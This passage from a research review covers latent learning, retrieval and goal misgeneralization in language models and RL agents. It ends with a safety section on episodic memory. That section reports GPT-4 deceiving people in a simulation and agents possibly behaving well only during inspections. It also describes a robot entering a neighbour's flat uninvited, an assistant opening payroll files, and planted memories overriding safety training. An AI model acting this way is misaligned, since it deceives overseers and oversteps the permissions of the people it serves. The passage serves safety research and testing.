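Checking candidates may also explain a finding about larger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the person or thing that came second in the source text, and reverse questions asked for the one that came first. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones, counting only facts it could complete in their original context. With reasoning, the gap fell to 2 points. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no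 harder than the direct ones for any model.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse. But a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so a model could check each one in the trained direction. Facts from Wikipedia may also appear elsewhere in the opposite order. GPT-5's small remaining gap therefore doesn't contradict the poor results on strict reversals, which come from experiments that controlled the order of every fact.

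### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning also improves recall of facts that probably appeared in the training data in the form the question requires. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning, the models were more likely to find the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. Simple questions benefited about as much as complex ones, so breaking a problem into steps can't be the main reason for the improvement.

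Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model was more accurate than without reasoning, at 26.2% against 20.6% on one set of questions and 55.4% against 45.7% on another. Very long filler made performance worse.

The rest came largely from recalling related facts. The model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after listing the earlier kings. It also succeeded with reasoning switched off when the researchers gave it that list without the answer. In general, a short list of facts from the model's own reasoning recovered most of the benefit. This is close to retrieval, with one fact cueing another. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test meaningless filler for comparison, so extra computation may account for some of their gains too.

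A model can also retrieve false information from its own weights. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, reasoning traces containing only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

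Training can improve this use of reasoning, though it is less clear what changes. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling four reasoning models to "think step-by-step" raised their recall by an average of 0.8 points. On mathematics, the same instruction slightly lowered the scores of three of them. Ma and Hewitt took this as a sign that models could reason better about facts. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on trivia and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Google queries, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on a much harder set.

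The reasoning itself did not look much better. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and the model often just named the correct answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt did not test reinforcement learning without reasoning. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it could have produced much of the gain.

Changing the prompt alone can make a larger difference when the knowledge has a clear structure. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 trailed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 24 points on a test of medical concepts. Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to work through the concept hierarchy step by step cut the gap to 7 points.

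Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, separated recalling facts from using them. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a question and up to ten related facts, none containing the answer, and trained it to write the missing facts. A separate model with fixed weights then answered the question. Average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. Because the answering model never changed, the improvement must have come from the added text. However, Qwen2.5-7B could have worked out the answer and written it as one of the facts.

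### Whether a model still needs an external memory

The reasoning experiments support Lampinen and colleagues' claim that models use information more flexibly when it is in context. They also show that latent learning doesn't always require an external memory, because on syllogisms a model that wrote out its own memories did almost as well as one with every document in its context. This is compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' view that retrieval is one of several partly overlapping solutions.

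An external store remains much better for strict reversals, because a search for "Aristotle" finds the sentence about his teacher without going through a list of philosophers. The search also returns the original text, whereas what a model recalls may be made up.

Reasoning can only recover what training has put into the weights, so in any model it is no substitute for a record of something the model never learned. Chaudhry and colleagues' model had about 20 documents for each category, while an assistant may encounter an important fact only once. Still, *SSRL* (2025) reports that models trained to search their own knowledge consistently beat models that used external search engines, including Google. But models that had not been trained to follow instructions did better with outside information.

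The two methods could also work together on requests like the one about the lily centerpiece, where reasoning about the flowers could lead to a search for a cat. But the model would have to bring up cats without a cue, whereas the questions in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments always included a name or description to start from.

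## Agents given goals they were never trained to reach

An agent learning to find certain objects in a maze often passes others that it is never trained to reach in that maze. These other objects are latent goals. Lampinen and colleagues built a gridworld, a maze laid out on a grid of squares, to test whether an agent can go to a latent goal when told to. The test resembles the experiments in which rats ran past food or water they did not need. It also requires more of a network than the text tasks did, because the agent has to make a long series of moves and not just recall one fact.

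### The mazes

Each maze consists of square rooms, three floor squares on a side, separated by walls with enough doors that the agent can get from any room to any other. The agent sees only the five-by-five block of squares centered on it, so from the middle of a room it sees just that room and its walls. It can step onto any of the eight neighboring squares. The maze contains 20 objects, and a cue indicates which one the agent should find.

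In each maze, 15 of the 20 objects serve as goals during training. The agent never has to find the other five, though it often sees them. Lampinen and colleagues picked a different five for each maze, so an object that is latent in one maze can be a goal in others, much like the withheld symbols in the codebooks test. The agent can therefore learn what a red sphere looks like and what a cue to find it means, but it gets no practice reaching the sphere in a maze where the sphere is latent.

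There are two versions of the test, which differ in more than the method of training:

| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Pixels | Text characters for walls, objects and itself |
| How it learns | By trial and error | By predicting each step in records of optimal paths |
| Number of mazes | 3,072, some far more common than others | 100, all equally common |
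| Rooms in each maze | 49 | 25 |
| Goals in each episode | Five, one after another | One |
| What retrieval supplies | Relevant and irrelevant episodes | Relevant episodes only |

As in the text tasks, the agent also learns to reproduce what it observes, including the objects it passes.

In the reinforcement learning version, the second most common maze appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common maze appears in about one episode in nine, and the rarest in about one in 26,000. The agent can memorize the common mazes, but it also regularly encounters unfamiliar ones, where it has to rely on what it has seen since the episode began. All five goals in an episode are in the same maze, so an object the agent sees while looking for the first goal may be the third goal.

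### How much retrieval helped

In both versions, agents with oracle retrieval reached latent goals significantly more often than agents without it. But these agents still reached latent goals far less often than trained goals, whereas retrieval had made models very accurate on the latent reversals and codebook exercises.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that using a memory to carry out a long series of actions is harder than recalling a single fact. Small errors add up over a long route. An agent that chose the right move 97% of the time and could never recover from a wrong one would complete a 30-move route only 40% of the time. Real agents can often recover, so this example exaggerates the effect.

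The text models processed retrieved episodes afresh, but the reinforcement learning agent received internal states it had saved during the original episodes, and its weights had changed since then. It might have done better if it had reprocessed the old observations.

Agents without retrieval scored well above zero on latent goals, unlike the text models on their latent tests. This isn't necessarily latent learning, because an agent wandering around a maze will sometimes find the right object before time runs out. A good comparison would be the same agent's success rate in mazes it has never seen. If it found 30% of latent goals in a familiar maze and 30% of goals in unfamiliar ones, its experience of the familiar maze would not have helped.

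Two further experiments show that an agent can have the right episode and still fail to use it. When Lampinen and colleagues gave the reinforcement learning agent one goal per episode instead of five, it still did well on trained goals but failed on latent ones, even with retrieval. This matches the earlier result for text models trained without within-document examples. When the researchers cut the number of mazes from 3,072 to 100, the agent with retrieval again did poorly on latent goals, possibly because it can memorize 100 mazes and so gains little from learning to use retrieved episodes.

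Retrieval helped the imitation agents even though they had only 100 mazes and one goal per episode, and it is unclear why. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of training favor different solutions, or that text characters are easier to work with than pixels, but they leave the question open.

The choice of episodes may be another reason. For the imitation agents, the researchers retrieved only episodes from the same maze in which the agent had seen the object, and found that they also had to choose episodes starting at or near the agent's current position. The oracle therefore supplied a path past the right object from the right starting point, which solved much of the navigation problem before the agent moved. This makes the result weaker evidence for flexible use of memory than the codebooks test, where the model received the whole definition and had to pick out the pairs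 it needed.

Longer inputs do not explain the benefit of retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues gave imitation agents without retrieval longer sequences or larger training batches, but the agents improved little, except when the original sequences were very short.

### Earlier agents with external memories

Researchers were adding external memories to reinforcement learning agents well before 2025. They mostly studied whether a memory helps an agent learn faster or do better at its usual tasks, not whether it helps with a goal the agent has never pursued.

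In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) gave an agent a memory of how well its past actions had turned out. To judge an action, the agent looks up the 50 most similar situations in which it took that action before and averages their stored values, giving closer matches more weight, as nearest-neighbor language models do. It can add a new value to the memory at once, without waiting for many small changes to its network. After 10 million frames of play on Atari video games, its median score was 55% of human level, while the best of the standard agents without such a memory reached 22%. By 40 million frames, one of those agents had overtaken it, scoring 89% to its 83%.

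This memory helps little with latent goals because it stores how much reward followed an action, not what happened along the way. If turning left in a corridor once led to the blue pyramid, the memory holds a high value for turning left there. That value doesn't help the agent find the red sphere, even if the agent passed the sphere on the same trip.

In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) stored the contents of the agent's working memory at the end of each task. In one experiment, the agent had to find a hidden goal on a four-by-four grid, and a barcode identified each hiding place. The first time the agent saw a barcode, it searched the grid. The second time, it retrieved its saved state and took one of the shortest paths to the goal. The researchers had frozen the weights, so the improvement must have come from the memory. But this is ordinary recall, because the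 agent was returning to a goal it had already looked for and found.

Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to latent learning by letting agents retrieve experiences from other tasks. They used 40 tasks in which an agent moves through rooms and follows instructions, such as to fetch a key. Trained on 200,000 recorded runs per task, agents without retrieval succeeded 45% of the time. Success rose to 64% when the memory contained runs of the current task, and to 74% when it contained runs of all 40, so experience from one task was useful in another. The agent drew on other tasks 54% of the time when the current task was made up of simpler ones, and 21% of the time when it was not. However, the agent had trained on all 40 tasks, and Goyal and colleagues left testing it on a new task for future work.

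In *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment, giving an agent that played Go on a nine-by-nine board access to about 50 million positions from expert games. For each position it faced, the agent retrieved similar ones, along with the moves that followed and the result of the game. It then played against Pachi, a Go program whose style led to positions unlike the stored ones. When the researchers added about 600,000 positions from games against Pachi, the agent won more often without further training. The agent's goal was still to win at Go, but the experiment shows directly that adding to a memory can improve an agent whose weights stay the same.

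### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Suppose an agent has passed the red sphere a hundred times on its way to the blue pyramid, and then fails to reach the sphere when told to. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Missing information:** the agent never stored where the sphere is.
- **Inaccessible information:** its weights contain the location in some form, but the new cue does not call it up.
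- **A different goal:** the agent could reach the sphere but is pursuing something else.

The last of these, goal misgeneralization, occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still skillfully reached the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. The reward in training was correct, but moving right and reaching the coin had always earned the same points, so nothing in training favored pursuing the coin over moving right.

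Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. So few levels might not always be enough, because rare cases have little effect on the average score. An agent that ignores the coin could lose all 10 points on those levels, yet its average would fall by at most 0.2. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training objective that gives such cases more weight. The objective is to minimize regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score, in the environment where that difference is largest. In this example, the largest difference is the full 10 points.

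The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to maximizing average reward, but not when it comes close to minimizing worst-case regret. In gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the solution the theory requires.

Agents can also have consistent preferences among objects they never trained to reach. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes. Some learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, while others learned to reach one object and then trained on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

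To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modeled the agent's choices as

p(A rather than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. The training had not required this consistency. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. An agent's latest training goal therefore does not reliably predict what it will pursue in a new situation.

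It is also hard to predict which feature of a goal an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than color. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, following color rather than shape.

None of these agents received a cue naming its goal. In Lampinen and colleagues' gridworld, the cue changes from one task to the next, so training strongly favors following it. Goal misgeneralization is probably less common there, but an agent might still, for example, head for a familiar goal whenever it receives a cue it has never had in that maze.

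### Using retrieval to find the cause of a failure

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem more strictly than Langosco and colleagues do, counting a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it can quickly learn to do it well, for instance with a better prompt or a little extra training.

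Adding an old episode to an agent's context while its weights stay fixed is similar to giving it a better prompt. This suggests a way to distinguish the three explanations. The predictions below are an inference from the experiments described here and not an established procedure:

| Explanation | Can the agent recall the location when tested another way? | Without the episode | With the episode |
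|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No | It searches | It goes to the sphere |
| Inaccessible information | Yes | It searches | It goes to the sphere |
| A different goal | Yes or no | It heads for something else | It still heads for something else |

If the agent reaches the sphere once the old episode showing its location is in context, the problem was probably memory. If the agent still goes to the pyramid, the problem is more likely its goal. A better memory would help an agent that can't find the sphere, but it might only make a misdirected agent more effective at reaching the wrong object.

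Retrieval should help whether information is missing from a model's weights or merely inaccessible, so an improvement from retrieval can't distinguish the two. In the codebooks test, the researchers distinguished them by having the model recite the definition. The imitation agents learn to predict what they will see as well as how to move, which would allow a similar check. Researchers could start an agent along an old path and see whether it predicts the red sphere before the sphere comes into view. Lampinen and colleagues report no such check for the mazes, so their results show that retrieved episodes helped the agents, but not whether the weights already contained the locations.

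The test can mislead, because an agent that fails even with the episode may have the right goal but be unable to use what it retrieved. This probably happened to the agents that trained on one goal per episode. The agent's behavior can offer a clue, since an agent that can't use a memory should wander, while one with a different goal should head somewhere in particular.

An agent could also succeed for the wrong reason. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and trained alongside an expert bot that always got the order right. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot despite repeated penalties. It did so even though it could observe the penalties and had never been rewarded simply for following.

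An agent that trains with an oracle might similarly learn to follow whatever path is retrieved. It would appear to be looking for the red sphere as long as the path led there. Deliberately supplying an episode whose path leads elsewhere would therefore be a useful addition to the test. An agent that is really looking for the sphere should abandon that path once it is clear that the sphere is not there.

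### Following an old path or planning a new one

Even when an agent reaches a goal it never trained on, the gridworld results can be explained without assuming that it has a world model (an internal representation of its surroundings and of what its actions would lead to) or uses one to plan.

The agent can see only objects within two squares in each direction, so a retrieved path on which the object appears must pass close to it. An imitation agent that starts where the old path started can copy the recorded moves until the object comes into view. It then needs at most two more steps, unless a wall is in the way. It must leave the path at the right point, so blind copying isn't enough, but it doesn't need a map of the maze.

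An agent can reach a goal it has never actually pursued without retrieving a path or planning one when the goal appears. Carvalho and colleagues tested several algorithms on new goals in a maze where a shortcut had opened. Multitask Preplay, which practices other goals in simulation during training, reached the new goals 98% of the time by acting on values it had already learned. Three methods that also relied on learned values but had not practiced in this way succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time.

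Three kinds of test would provide better evidence of planning:

| Test | What changes | An agent that copies an old path | An agent that plans with an accurate map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | A door on the old path closes | Gets stuck or starts to search | Takes another route |
| Shortcut | A new door opens | Keeps to the old path | Uses the door if it makes the route shorter |
| Changed reward | Crossing a room on the old path now incurs a penalty | Crosses the room anyway | Goes around it if the penalty is large enough |

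A detour test is fair only if the agent could have learned about the other route. The test would be most revealing if no single episode contained the whole detour. Suppose one old episode shows a door between the first and second rooms, and another shows a door between the second and third. An agent that walks from the first room to the third must have combined the two episodes, because it has no complete path to copy.

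Failing a shortcut test is weaker evidence than passing one. In Carvalho and colleagues' maze, people usually kept to the old route, which took 61 moves, even though the shortcut took 55. People can plan, so they may have kept to it because saving six moves wasn't worth the effort of planning a new route. But an agent that takes a shortcut it has never used can't simply be copying a route it took before.

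In a changed-reward test, the agent has to know about the change before it sets out. Otherwise it has no reason to avoid the room, even if it can plan. It also has to have learned elsewhere what a penalty means, just as a fair test of latent goals uses objects the agent has looked for in other mazes.

Ritter and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates copying from planning. In each round, the agent chose between two actions. The first usually led to state 1 and the second to state 2, but each occasionally led to the other state. In some rounds, a cue referred to an earlier round, and the agent would get the same reward as in that round if it reached the same state.

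Suppose that in the earlier round the agent chose the first action, landed in state 2 by chance and received a reward. An agent that simply repeats actions that worked will choose the first action again, while one that considers where its actions usually lead will choose the second, because that action is more likely to lead to state 2. Ritter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their agent's choices and found that it had learned to use its memories in the second way. A trained agent can thus combine a retrieved experience with its knowledge of how the environment works, at least when it only has to think one step ahead.

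Lampinen and colleagues report no detour, shortcut or changed-reward tests for their gridworld. The agents may be planning, or they may be following old paths and recognizing the target when they see it.

### What a growing memory means for safety

A larger memory improved the Go agent without further training, and the gridworld results suggest that memory can also help an agent reach new goals. An agent's abilities depend on both its weights and its memory, so a safety test run with an empty memory may soon be out of date.

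An AI office assistant might fail to find the payroll files when its developers test it, then come across them several times over the next month while doing other jobs. If it can use those experiences flexibly, it may then be able to open the files on request, although nobody trained it to. Agents' current difficulty with latent goals offers some protection against this, but better retrieval would weaken that protection.

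DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, raises a broader concern that nobody can know in advance what an agent will experience after its release, and that it is equally hard to predict how the agent will use its memories. In one example, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbor's apartment to borrow sugar. Later, when the owner asks it to bake cookies, the robot lets itself into the apartment. It has reused an old experience for a new goal, as latent learning requires, but it did not understand that the owner had first asked for permission.

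DeChant also warns that recalled episodes might weaken an agent's safety training. Researchers have found that a few examples of bad behavior in a language model's context can sometimes override its training to be harmless, and that several hundred can be even more effective. DeChant hypothesizes that retrieved memories might have the same effect, whether by accident or because someone planted them. This is plausible because many systems retrieve a memory by placing it in the context, like any other example.

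The argument about deception has less support. To keep up a complicated lie, an agent has to remember what it has done and told people. As evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad holds thoughts about the present task, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with memories of earlier tasks. DeChant is also concerned that agents could reveal private information about the people around them, and that they could learn when safety inspections usually happen and behave well only then.

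Episodic memory could also make agents safer. A reliable record of what an agent did would help people monitor it and explain its actions. DeChant further argues that people can more easily withhold an agent's own history from it than facts about the world. Those facts are on the internet, and deleting knowledge from a model's weights does not yet work reliably. But an agent's experiences may exist only in its memory, where its owner can delete them.

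To secure these benefits, DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The format should allow users to detach the memories from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

An external store of episodes fits these principles much better than a system that trains its weights on each day's conversations. The rule against editing is harder to reconcile with agents that rewrite old notes to save space. Letting users delete any episode also conflicts with monitoring, because they can erase the record of what went wrong.

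Detaching a memory may not remove everything the agent gained from it. When Humphreys and colleagues replaced the retrieved Go positions with random ones, the agent that searched ahead before each move still played better than an agent trained without retrieval. Apparently, some of the useful information had passed into its weights during training. This matters less if the agent collects its memories only after training, which is the case DeChant considers.

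Latent information also makes it hard to decide which memories to delete. A record of the office assistant fetching a sales report looks harmless, even if the payroll files were in the same folder. A reviewer would have to imagine every later task the record might help with, which is as hard as deciding in advance what to add to a training set.

Testing the agent directly may be more practical. DeChant suggests building sets of tasks to compare how well models behave with and without episodic memory. The gridworld offers a model for such tests. Developers could regularly ask an agent to do things it should not be able to do, once with its current memory and once without it. If the agent succeeds only with the memory, an experience since its release has given it a new ability.
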